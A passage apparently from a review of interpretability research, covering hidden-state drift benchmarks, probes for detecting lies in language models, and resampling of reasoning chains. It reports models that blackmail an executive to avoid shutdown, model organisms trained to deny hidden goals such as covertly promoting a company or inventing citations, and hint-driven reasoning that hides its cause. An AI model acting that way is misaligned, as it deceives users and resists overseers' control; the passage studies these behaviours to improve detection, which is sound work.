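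Shi and colleagues designed EpiStableBench to separate this kind of shift from changes specific to one question. It contains 4,411 items (2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems) and 76,766 queries. For each item, they varied the wording, format, context and language of the question while keeping the correct answer the same. They tested 16 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

They took the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer, and used an approximate linear map to carry states from different layers into a common space. They then averaged the states over all versions of an item in one condition, such as translation. To remove the shared shift, they looked for one transformation that would bring the averages in the new condition as close as possible to those for the original questions:

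$$A(h) = sRh + b$$

Here $s$ changes the scale, $R$ rotates or reflects, and $b$ shifts. They fitted the transformation on four fifths of the items and applied it to the rest, so an item could not influence its own correction. What remains is the drift specific to the item, which they divided by the typical distance between two items of the same kind, such as two facts about people's native languages. If $D$ is this ratio, combined over conditions and layers, the stability score is

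$$\frac{1}{1+D}$$

The shared transformation accounted for 93.2 to 95.8 percent of the squared drift, so most of the raw drift reflects the condition rather than the item. The remaining 4.2 to 6.8 percent is not negligible, because taking the square root gives a drift of about 20 to 26 percent of the original distance.

That remainder can still be large compared with the distance between facts. Qwen2.5-7B's stability score on facts averaged 0.407, which corresponds to a drift 1.5 times the typical distance between two facts of the same kind. Its average on mathematics problems was 0.624, or a drift of 0.6 times the typical distance. These ratios depend on the choice of comparison items, and facts of the same kind may lie close together because their questions are nearly identical.

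Removing a shared shift can also remove a real difference in processing. If a model answered every French question by first translating it into English, the effect on its hidden states might be similar for all items, and the correction would subtract part of that effect. The method works better for finding items whose hidden states change unusually when the format changes than for deciding whether the format changes how the model works.

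### Do unstable answers fail more often?

If drift reflects something important about how a model reached an answer, it should help predict when the model will get an altered version of the item wrong. Shi and colleagues tested this on items that a model had answered correctly in the original wording. They calculated each item's stability from all but one type of alteration, then measured the model's accuracy on the remaining type. Qwen2.5-7B was 83.8 percent accurate on the most stable items and 66.3 percent accurate on the least stable.

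This comparison starts from questions the model answers correctly, but it doesn't require the answers to stay correct in the conditions used to calculate stability. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its original wording but gets the reworded and reformatted versions wrong. Its hidden states will probably have changed, because they now lead to different answers, and it will probably get the translation wrong too. The 17.5-point gap could therefore come partly from visible changes in the answers, rather than from hidden states that change while the answer stays the same.

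Another test suggests that outputs carry much of the same information as the stability score. When Shi and colleagues predicted failures from a strong set of output features, the AUC was 0.715 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.599 for Qwen2.5-3B. Adding the stability score raised these only to 0.717 and 0.610. Adding a further score, based on whether the distances between items of the same kind kept their order, raised them to 0.733 and 0.615. All items in a group share that further score, so some of the gain may come from identifying groups that are harder to answer.

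Correcting for shared shifts made drift more informative about changed answers. Adding the corrected drift to a classifier that already used the model, the kind of fact and the condition raised the AUC by 1.20 points. When Shi and colleagues used a transformation fitted to the wrong condition, the gain was only 0.11 points and could have been zero. The corrected drift therefore contains a little information about individual items.

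### Which directions matter for the answer

Most directions in a hidden state may have little effect on a particular answer, so a large movement along them need not matter. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how much of the drift lay in directions that do affect the answer. Most of the EpiStableBench team also worked on this November study, which covers 15 models and 19,452 facts about species and landmarks. Each fact is posed as a four-choice question with a picture. The researchers reworded or translated the question, replaced the picture with a closer or more distant view, or reordered the options.

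For each original question, they calculated how a small change in the hidden state would affect the logits of the four options, which gives at most four directions. In four models, these directions accounted for only 2.2 percent of the squared drift from rewordings and new views, and 10.1 percent of the squared drift from reordering the options.

The 2.2 percent is still more than chance would produce. The hidden states of these models have 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions, so four directions would contain only about 0.1 percent of a drift in a random direction. The remaining 97.8 percent may still affect later words, or affect the answer through nonlinear steps that the calculation misses because it is accurate only for small changes.

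The researchers then tested how well different measures of drift identified answers that had flipped. All the tests started from a classifier that knew the model, the condition, the type of question and the original margin:

| Information added to the classifier | AUC for flips |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.835 |
| Drift in four random directions | 0.861 |
| Total drift | 0.868 |
| Drift in the answer directions | 0.884 |
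| Estimated loss of the answer's lead, using another item's directions | 0.873 |
| Estimated loss of the answer's lead, using the item's own directions | 0.901 |

Even random directions helped, since an input that causes a large movement tends to cause some movement in every direction. The answer directions helped more, especially when the researchers accounted for the size of the original answer's lead.

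Shi and colleagues distinguish two protocols. The first, used for the tests in the table, calculates drift on the same altered input whose answer may have flipped. It shows which kinds of drift accompany a flip, but it can't show that drift predicts one. For the second, which tests prediction, the researchers left out one condition, calculated stability from the other four, and measured accuracy on the one left out. In DeepSeek-VL-7B, when stability was scored by the estimated loss of lead, accuracy was 18.0 percentage points higher on the most stable quarter of items than on the least stable quarter. As in EpiStableBench, the conditions used for the score could include wrong answers.

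Reordering the options can change a model's top-1 token without changing the meaning of its answer. If the right option moves from B to D and the model still chooses it, the hidden state should move toward "D", and a calculation based on the original order may count this as a loss of support for the right answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score for keeping its lead was 0.832 after rewordings but 0.412 after reordering. A score of 0.412 corresponds to losing 1.4 times the original lead, enough to change the answer, yet accuracy reportedly remained largely unchanged across conditions. At least part of the apparent instability probably comes from the new letter.

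The study's strongest evidence comes from cases where the answer stayed the same. The researchers divided each hidden state into 64 blocks of neighboring numbers and estimated how much each block contributed to the right answer's lead over its strongest rival. They then measured how much these contributions overlapped between the original and altered inputs. LLaVA-1.5-13B correctly answered that a museum was in Brisbane both when they reworded the question and when they used a closer photograph. The right answer kept almost all of its estimated lead both times, but the overlap was 0.97 for the rewording and 0.43 for the photograph.

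Such cases were fairly common. Among altered inputs that the models answered correctly, 12.4 percent of those in the top quarter for keeping their lead were in the bottom quarter for overlap. The figure would have been about 25 percent if the two measures were unrelated.

Low-overlap inputs also failed more often later. The researchers matched high- and low-overlap inputs for confidence and added a series of random disturbances to the pictures. The share of inputs that had stayed correct throughout fell from 99.1 to 97.7 percent for high-overlap inputs and from 96.9 to 89.3 percent for low-overlap inputs. Because the two groups had similar confidence, this result is better evidence of a hidden difference than the earlier accuracy gaps. It doesn't establish that the model used a different process for the low-overlap inputs, since the blocks are arbitrary groupings rather than known components.

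### Two languages and fifteen notations

In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, a study of translation, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the work on pictures. They tested Qwen1.5-1.8B on 400 short chains of cause and effect in English and Chinese, such as a toaster heating, bread toasting and an aroma spreading. They also wrote versions that put the effect before the cause. The model was right about 91 percent of the time on the normal order in both languages, 88.5 percent on reversed English and about 77 percent on reversed Chinese.

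Wang and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the chain, using only pairs in which both answers were correct. The English and Chinese versions were the most similar in most layers, and normal and reversed Chinese were the least similar in the middle layers. In the last layers, all the pairs were fairly similar. They conclude that when the model reasons correctly, it arrives at a shared representation whatever the language or word order.

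Wang and colleagues filtered out pairs with a wrong answer. Those pairs might have been just as similar, so the experiment can't link similarity to correct reasoning. The filter also selects different chains for different comparisons. Given the accuracies, between 82 and 91 percent of chains could pass the filter when comparing English with Chinese, but only between 68 and 77 percent when comparing the two Chinese orders.

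There is also no comparison with unrelated chains, and a high cosine similarity can be misleading without one. In Qwen3-VL-2B, even unrelated pictures had an average similarity of 0.77 (a distance of 0.228). Wani and colleagues could therefore call a similarity of about 0.82 evidence of extensive drift, though without that baseline it might look like evidence of a shared representation.

Writing the same problem in a different notation can also make it much easier or harder for a model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, wrote each of 100 logic-circuit problems in 15 notations designed to have the same meaning. The model had to work out how many outputs would change if one input were flipped. Qwen3-32B scored 100 percent when the circuit was a list of Boolean expressions, 88.8 percent when it was in ordinary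 English, and 12.5 percent when it was a trace of signals passing through the gates.

A filter that required the correct answer in both the Boolean and trace notations would keep only 12.5 percent of the cases. Since the answer is a small whole number, some of those would probably be lucky guesses. We would learn little about how the notations affect processing in general by comparing hidden states on this sample.

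Yang and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy to how each notation activates and organizes the model's knowledge. To support this, they use attention patterns instead of distances between hidden states, but these patterns don't correspond closely to accuracy. Their measure of organization, based on how similar attention is from layer to layer, was 0.364 for ordinary English and 0.369 for the signal trace, although the model did far better with English. The experiment shows that inputs with the same meaning can differ greatly in difficulty, but it doesn't establish what inside the model causes the difference.

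### The choice of layer

Measured drift also depends on which layers a researcher compares. In EpiStableBench, Shi and colleagues ranked 16 models by their average stability over the last quarter of the layers. When they used layers between 40 and 60 percent of the way through the network, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.14 with the original. Using only the final layer gave a correlation of 0.60. Using the last quarter without first mapping the states into a common space gave a correlation of 0.47.

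The paper justified its choice of late layers with activation patching. In the last quarter of the network, patching the original question's last-token state into the run on an altered version recovered the right answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a state from a different item of the same kind. Between 40 and 50 percent of the way through the network, the original question's state recovered the right answer 38 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the other item's state.

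The late layers clearly contain the answer, which is almost guaranteed because the final state determines the next-token probabilities. This makes them a sensible place to look for drift that affects the answer. Different computations that lead to the same answer are harder to detect there because they may have already converged, so a researcher interested in processing needs to report drift layer by layer.

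### Controls that could connect drift to processing

The output comparison needs to be at least as strict as the claim it supports. A researcher can record the full next-token distribution for the original and altered inputs, then report hidden-state drift separately for flipped answers, unchanged answers, and unchanged answers with nearly the same distribution. If drift shrinks sharply as the distributions get closer, much of it probably reflects output differences that comparing answers alone doesn't detect.

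Interpreting drift also requires a lower and an upper point of comparison. For the lower one, the November study used trivial edits, such as asking the model to look at the image carefully or resaving the image with slight compression. In Qwen3.5-9B, these edits reduced the overlap measure about as much as rewordings and new views did. Without this control, the effect of the rewordings could have been mistaken for a meaningful change in the support for the answer.

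Researchers usually use unrelated inputs for the upper point, but those tend to have different answers as well. In the November study, the correct answer to each comparison item always had a different letter from the original's, so some of the greater distance may come from the letter. Unrelated questions with the same answer and similar probabilities would make a better comparison. If a reworded question's hidden state is as far from the original's as theirs are, it resembles the original's no more than the hidden state of any other question with the same output does.

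To test whether hidden-state drift without a change in answer predicts failure, researchers should calculate drift only from conditions in which the answer stayed the same, match the items on margin and difficulty, and then measure accuracy in new conditions. Excluding conditions in which the answer changed would remove the visible inconsistency that may account for part of the gap in EpiStableBench. The test with random disturbances comes closest to this design.

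Prediction still wouldn't establish that the processing differed, because the same process can produce a fragile answer when it has weaker evidence. Researchers need to intervene on intermediate steps to establish that. Suppose a question asks for the capital of the country where a landmark stands. They could replace the part of the hidden state that represents the country and check whether the answer changes to the new country's capital. If the swap works in the original wording but not in the translation, and a search of the translation's other layers and positions finds no equivalent, the model probably reaches the same answer in different ways. If the swap works equally well in both, the two runs share at least that step, however far apart their hidden states are.

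## Probes for hidden intent when the text gives nothing away

Representation drift measures how far a hidden state has moved, but not what the movement represents. To look for something specific, such as whether a statement is a lie, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on hidden states. If a probe could separate lies from honest statements with exactly the same wording, the hidden states would have to differ even though the text was the same. Few experiments come close to this, because lies and honest statements usually differ in wording.

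### Detecting a lie or detecting its wording

A linear probe gives each hidden state a score:

$$\text{score}(h) = w\cdot h + b$$

The researcher collects hidden states from texts labeled honest or deceptive and chooses $w$ and $b$ so that states from the deceptive texts score higher. An AUC of 0.5 on new texts would be no better than chance.

The fitting procedure uses any difference that separates the labels. If every deceptive example came from a prompt containing "secretly", a probe could score perfectly by detecting that word. *Position* (2026) tested published deception probes on falsehoods that weren't meant to mislead anyone: sarcasm, answers in a game of "wrong answers only", and deceptive lines that the model was rehearsing as an actor or translating. The probes often flagged these as deceptive.

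*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) is more favorable to probes. It studied probes built from pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of training data only 2.5 percent. The paper concludes that such probes capture the intent to deceive rather than superficial content. But a probe that merely detected the instructions' wording would also depend heavily on which instructions the researcher chose, so these figures are consistent with both explanations.

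### Matching the last token

Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found and removed one such confound in *MIRAGE*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 20 prompts asking it to use a tool to send credentials to an outsider, and 20 asking it to use a tool for ordinary work. They trained a probe at each layer on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

The AUC was 1.000 everywhere, including the embedding layer. This was suspicious because the embedding layer only looks up a vector for each token and has no information about the rest of the prompt. The malicious prompts ended in 13 different tokens and the ordinary ones in five others, with no overlap, so the probe could succeed by recognizing the last token. Revankar and colleagues then gave every prompt the same closing sentence:

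| Prompts | AUC at embedding layer | Average AUC over the 28 later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Same closing sentence | 0.500 | 0.999 |
| Same closing sentence, credentials in every prompt | 0.500 | 0.977 |
| Original, labels shuffled | 0.487 | 0.510 |

The control rules out the last token's identity as the explanation for the later layers' scores. The shuffled labels also make it unlikely that the probe was just fitting noise, a real risk with 40 prompts and 3,584 numbers per hidden state.

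The experiment matched only one token of the input, so the probe could still be responding to the wording of the rest of the prompt. From the first layer on, attention can bring information about earlier words to the last position, and the AUC was already 1.000 after that layer. One layer is enough to pick up a telltale phrase but allows little planning. Revankar and colleagues think the probe detects whether the model will encode data itself or hand the job to a tool. But both sets of prompts in this experiment sent the work to a tool, so they differed mainly in whether the request was malicious. The experiment also did not match the outputs under any definition of behaviorally identical.

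### What can differ behind the same text

Apart from rounding noise, a model's weights and the tokens it reads determine its hidden states, so no probe can separate two runs of the same model on exactly the same tokens. A text-matched experiment therefore needs a difference that the reader of the transcript can't see, either in the weights or in a hidden part of the input, such as the system prompt (the developer's instructions before the conversation) or the model's written reasoning.

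Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built such tests in *Telling FIBS* for "knowing falsehoods", statements that contradict what the model believes. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the context clearly supports it, the model states it when nothing pushes it to answer otherwise, or the model's training required it. They therefore don't have to establish that the model intended to deceive.

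The probes were trained on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in which the text or common knowledge shows whether a statement is false. They were then tested on statements whose falsity depends on facts about the particular model, so they could not have learned wording peculiar to those tests during training. The most elaborate probe, called axial, is a small transformer that reads six layers across the last question and reply.

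After each answer, the researchers added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and supplied the reply themselves. They scored the transcript once with each reply and subtracted:

$$\text{contrast} = \text{score}(\text{``Yes.''}) - \text{score}(\text{``No.''})$$

In most tests, the researchers removed the model's written reasoning before taking this measurement. The probe therefore reads hidden states from when the model rereads the finished conversation, not from when it wrote the answer. A high score is evidence that the model distinguishes true from false replies about that answer, but only indirect evidence about how it produced the answer.

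For some tests, they used model organisms, models that researchers have deliberately trained to have an unwanted trait. The comparisons hold different things constant:

| Comparison | What matches | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| One organism denying its own goal or another goal | Weights, a denial as the answer | Goal in the question, wording |
| Two organisms denying the same goal | Goal in the question, a denial as the answer | Weights, wording |
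| One organism serving two kinds of customer | Weights, a denial of the same goal | One line of the system prompt, wording |
| One model given a right or wrong hint | Weights, exam question | Hinted letter, visible answer |
| One model on censored topics | Weights, general subject | Content of the answer, sometimes the question |

None of these comparisons requires a top-1, distribution or continuation match. In the first three, the answers match only in meaning, because both are denials. The final "Yes." is identical in every transcript only because the researchers inserted it.

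### Models that deny a hidden goal

All eight model organisms came from Qwen3.6-27B, and each had a hidden behavior that it had learned to deny. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared these false denials with the same organism's true denials of goals it didn't have. Their baseline was self-report, in which the model itself answers the follow-up question. The self-report score is the log-probability of admitting the lie minus that of denying it.

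| Hidden behavior | AUC of axial probe | AUC of self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gives Anthropic researchers uncritical praise | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Presents itself favorably in comparisons | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 |
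| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Answers math questions wrongly in English | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The probe did better than self-report on four organisms and worse on four others. With thresholds that kept the false alarm rate at or below 2 percent, the probe caught a median of 40 percent of the lies and self-report caught 39 percent.

Self-report uses only output probabilities. The transcript shows a denial whether or not the model is lying, but after one added question, the probabilities of what comes next differ between the two cases. In sequence theory, that question is a suffix that separates the two histories. These lies are therefore poor examples of different hidden states behind the same behavior, unless "the same behavior" means only that both answers are denials.

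The sample also over-represents lies that are easy to identify, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a false denial only if the model's reasoning had revealed the hidden goal. The probe wasn't given that reasoning, but the results still provide little evidence about lies for which the model never writes down the goal.

The failure on math is hard to interpret. When the researchers put an example of the hidden behavior in the previous turn, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They suggest that without the example the model may not believe it has the goal, so its denial may not be a lie. However, the example also puts a wrong math answer into the visible text. Without independent evidence of what the model believes, it is also hard for any result to count against the probe, because a low score can be explained as a missing belief. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions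 about another model's hidden states, also did worst on this organism, but it still reached 0.80.

### Traces of fine-tuning

In the comparison between two organisms, one truthfully denied a goal and the other falsely denied the same goal. The axial probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995. This comparison seems closest to the ideal design, but the organisms have different weights, and fine-tuning can leave traces unrelated to lying. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the hidden states of narrowly fine-tuned models differ from the original model's even on unrelated text. A trained classifier could tell two organisms apart from such traces alone, even if neither had ever lied.

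The FIBS probes are less vulnerable because their training labels mark true and false statements, not which organism produced them. Subtracting the two scores also helps. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $t$ to the hidden state whichever reply follows, a linear probe's contrast doesn't change:

$$w\cdot(h_{\text{Yes}}+t) - w\cdot(h_{\text{No}}+t) = w\cdot(h_{\text{Yes}}-h_{\text{No}})$$

The axial probe is not linear, and real traces may depend on the reply, so the cancellation is only approximate.

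The Bird Labs organism is a better control. Its system prompt has a line marking the customer as enterprise or free. When asked about GPUs (the chips used to run AI models), the model promoted the company in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free ones. It denied having the goal in both cases, so by the researchers' account the denial is a lie to enterprise customers and true for free ones. The weights are the same in both cases, so a constant trace can't explain a difference between the two denials.

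The probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUC of 0.997 for enterprise customers and 0.745 for free customers. The drop is good evidence that the probe responds to whether the goal is active. But 0.745 is well above chance, even though both sets of denials should be honest for free customers. Some of the separation may come from the questions, which are about Bird Labs in only one set. Running the original Qwen model on the same transcripts would show how much the wording contributes for the other seven organisms.

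These organisms learned from concentrated material. In the Bird Labs case, about 70 percent of the training examples were questions about GPUs. A goal that a model acquired gradually during broad training might leave a weaker or different trace.

### Ten answers out of ten

Another test uses ordinary models and MMLU exam questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues first asked each question ten times without a hint. They kept it only if all ten answers gave the same letter, which they treated as the model's belief. They then added a note saying that the answer key marked one option as correct. In the honest version, the note gave the option the model believed. In the deceptive version, it gave a different option, which the model then defended. Finally, they asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and "Yes" was a lie only in the deceptive version.

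If a model gives its most likely letter with probability $p$, the question passes with a probability of about $p^{10}$. That is 90 percent when $p$ is 0.99, 35 percent when it is 0.9 and only 3 percent when it is 0.7. The rule therefore favors firm beliefs, including stable misconceptions, and removes nearly all tentative ones. Ten matching answers are still compatible with a $p$ as low as about 0.74 at the 95 percent confidence level, so passing doesn't guarantee near-certainty. The rule's strictness also varies by model, because the researchers sampled the largest Qwen model at a temperature of 0.6 and most others at 1.0.

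Most firm beliefs about exam questions are probably correct. If so, the deceptive transcripts would mostly defend wrong answers and the honest ones right answers, and a reader could often tell them apart, but only by knowing the right answers.

The researchers also applied a filter that works in almost the opposite direction, sampling each hinted prompt up to 16 times and keeping the first response that gave the required letter without mentioning the key. This left 197 to 601 questions per model on which the model consistently gave one answer but, when hinted, would defend another without mentioning the key. These questions may not be representative of the model's beliefs or lies in general.

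The axial probe and self-report both had AUCs near 1 on Qwen models from Qwen3.5-9B upward. The probe did better than self-report on three models, including the smallest Qwen. With a threshold set for a 5 percent false alarm rate on other data, the probe caught 53 to 97 percent of lies on the more capable models and wrongly flagged at most 7 percent of honest answers. On the two weakest models, it wrongly flagged at least 20 percent of honest answers.

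The probes also did well on politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer with the government's position. All four types of probe scored at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest, while self-report scored 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models. But the honest and dishonest answers differ in content, and another language model labeled them by reading the text, so the text would be uninformative only to a monitor with the same censorship. The labels covered only the clearest cases, leaving out 81 to 92 percent of answers, and each model's honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions.

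### Can anyone label a lie?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that these experiments face a more basic problem than wording. Testing a deception detector requires examples known to be deceptive, and labeling those examples requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

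A deceptive-looking response may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without reasoning about what they think, and a model trained to deny something may do so just as automatically. A deceptive-looking response may also be role-play. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario about a secret agent lying to the president, it wrote stage directions for its character, as if writing fiction. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Gemini models told that they were Qwen, a different company's model, maintained this so firmly under questioning that Smith and colleagues considered it a real change of belief.

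The last problem affects any experiment that measures a belief in one context and assumes it holds in another. An answer key is evidence, so a model could reasonably change its belief after seeing one. The follow-up question partly protects the FIBS test from this problem, because even if the key did change the model's belief, a claim that it would have given the same answer without the key is still false. The label then depends on whether the model can predict what it would have answered, which the ten samples don't establish.

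Researchers who target knowing falsehoods instead of strategic deception don't need to identify a motive. Smith and colleagues consider this promising but point out that reflexes, role-play and changes of belief also make it hard to tell when a model is knowingly saying something false.

They also question whether there must be anything for a probe to find. A lookup table that stores a language model's response to every prompt could match the model's behavior exactly, including responses that we would call lies. But the table would look up a lie the same way it looks up anything else, so a classifier trained on its internals for some lies would find no pattern to help it detect others. Two systems could therefore produce identical continuations without sharing an internal sign of deception.

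The best reply starts with the fact that such a lookup table couldn't exist, which Smith and colleagues concede in a footnote. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 18 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. A real model has to reuse computations across prompts, which makes shared internal patterns possible. The FIBS results suggest that some of these patterns exist, because probes trained on one kind of falsehood also worked on others, whereas nothing would transfer between entries in a lookup table.

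Reuse doesn't guarantee a shared pattern for deception in particular. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often finds a certain tactic by searching through moves, even though no component represents the tactic. The FIBS probes transferred between kinds of falsehood, but that doesn't show they would transfer to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says and so give evidence of its beliefs that conversation alone can't.

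## Resampling what comes next: experiments on reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. A probe reads the hidden states behind one such transcript, but the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and a different answer each time, because the software usually samples the tokens. To measure how much the outcome varies, a researcher can cut the chain at a chosen sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and count how often each outcome occurs. This method, called resampling, is the practical way to test for a continuation match, at least between final answers.

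### Two partial chains that both lead to B

Let $s$ be the question plus the reasoning up to the cut. In Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, the probability of a final answer $a$ is a sum over all the reasoning $t$ that could come next:

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\,p(a \mid s, t)$$

Nobody can compute this sum for a long chain, so researchers estimate it by the share of sampled continuations that end in $a$.

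Suppose two partial chains for a multiple-choice question both lead to answer B under greedy decoding. In 100 sampled continuations of each, the first chain leads to B 95 times and A 5 times, and the second leads to B 55 times and A 45 times. The 95 percent confidence intervals for B are about 89 to 98 percent and 45 to 64 percent, so the difference is not just luck. The estimated total variation distance between the two answer distributions is 0.40, even though the chains would count as identical if only their greedy answers were compared.

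### Which sentences change the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to measure how much each sentence in a chain affects the answer. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and scored each sentence as follows:

1. Cut the chain just before the sentence and sample 100 continuations, each of which starts with a replacement sentence.
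2. Discard the continuations whose replacement is too similar to the original, as judged by a model that turns sentences into vectors.
3. Cut the chain just after the original sentence and sample 100 continuations.
4. Calculate the KL divergence from the answers in step 2 to those in step 3.

An average chain had 144 sentences, so scoring every sentence takes over 14,000 continuations.

Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, had the largest effects on average. Sentences that recalled facts or did calculations had smaller effects. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, ranked calculations highest instead.

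A problem asking how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has shows why the methods disagree. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was initially going to answer 20, but the leading binary digit is zero and the right answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, which sharply raised the share of continuations that reached 19. Forced answers did not reveal the importance of this decision because the model had not yet done the conversion.

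The results come from only ten problems, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. A single sentence can more easily change the model's answer on these problems than on ones it nearly always solves, so the scores probably overstate how much sentences matter in general.

### Self-preservation and blackmail

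*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, applies resampling to decisions. In one scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant reads that an executive will shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail the executive, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." Such a sentence does not by itself show that a survival goal caused the blackmail.

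For each of four models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and resampled 100 times at each sentence. Deleting an idea once may have little effect if the model writes it again two sentences later, so they kept resampling until it stopped coming back. Self-preservation sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than for any other category. In continuations where the idea never returned, removing self-preservation sentences changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats.

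If the model would otherwise blackmail half the time, that is a change of two to four percentage points. Two sets of 100 samples, both drawn at a 50% rate, would typically differ by more than this by chance, so the measured effect is close to zero.

Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects, but this is partly built into the method. A continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten anyone is unlikely to end in a threat.

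The result doesn't rule out a survival goal. The emails about the shutdown remain in the prompt, and the hidden states may represent the goal even if no sentence mentions it. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding and acknowledge that they didn't measure the model's internal states. The result does show that the model's stated motive is poor evidence of what caused the decision.

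### Hand-written edits

Researchers have often tested the role of written reasoning by inserting a sentence of their own. Macar and colleagues compared this with sentences the model had produced itself when resampled at the same point. The inserted sentences expressed things such as doubt or ethical concern, which might discourage blackmail or, in a second scenario, whistleblowing. The table shows how the text immediately after the insertion responded:

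| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shifted | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, hand-written and resampled sentences shifted the immediate plan about equally often. But hand-written and borrowed sentences had small, inconsistent effects on the final decision, mostly near zero, while some resampled sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. After a hand-written or borrowed sentence, the model often continued with its earlier plan or soon returned to it.

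A model computes the same hidden states from the same tokens, whoever wrote them, so the difference must come from what the sentences say and how well they fit the preceding text. An experiment that uses generic hand-written edits can underestimate how much the content of a chain of thought matters.

### Hints that persist after removal

A hint can influence a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of B answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

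They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the chain, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with one more sentence each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they kept more of the chain, so the text still carried the hint's influence after the hint was gone. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30 percent less common in hinted chains.

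Macar and colleagues interpret this as biased but genuine reasoning, rather than a justification written after the model had settled on an answer. That is hard to establish because of how the chains were selected. Any chain that supports B will probably lead to B more often as the researcher keeps more of it, whether or not a hint led to it. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would make a useful comparison.

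The team used a design that needed less computation to study bias in hiring. They had Qwen3-8B assess résumés that were identical apart from the candidate's name, generated 500 chains for each version, and continued each chain only once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences across chains to get enough data to estimate their effects. Sentences that made an interview more likely tended to appear more often for candidates with higher interview rates, and sentences that made one less likely tended to appear more often for candidates with lower rates, though the correlation was only 0.25. Resampling also showed that "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect on the decision, even though a rejection followed it 99 percent of the time, because the earlier reasoning had already settled the outcome.

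### Same words, same answer or same meaning

To compare sets of continuations, a researcher has to decide whether to match them by exact text, parsed answer or meaning.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group by meaning using two-way entailment: two answers belong together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about France's capital. If $P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

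$$H = -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$$

It is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers spread over more meanings.

The choice of rule can reverse a verdict. One of Farquhar and colleagues' questions asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Suppose two runs give these answers over 100 samples each:

| Answer | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "1998" | 80 | 20 |
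| "In 1998" | 20 | 30 |
| "1 October 1998" | 0 | 50 |

When answers are compared as exact text, the total variation between the runs is 0.60. Two-way entailment lowers it to 0.50 by merging the first two answers. It leaves the third separate because the full date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the date. A parser that extracts only the year lowers the total variation to zero, so the runs match perfectly only if the exact day doesn't matter to the researcher. In the original study, entailment split the model's real answers to this question in the same way and wrongly flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

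Grouping by meaning was still useful overall. Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy from ten samples to predict which answers were wrong, with an average AUC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. An entropy that treated every wording as different averaged 0.691.

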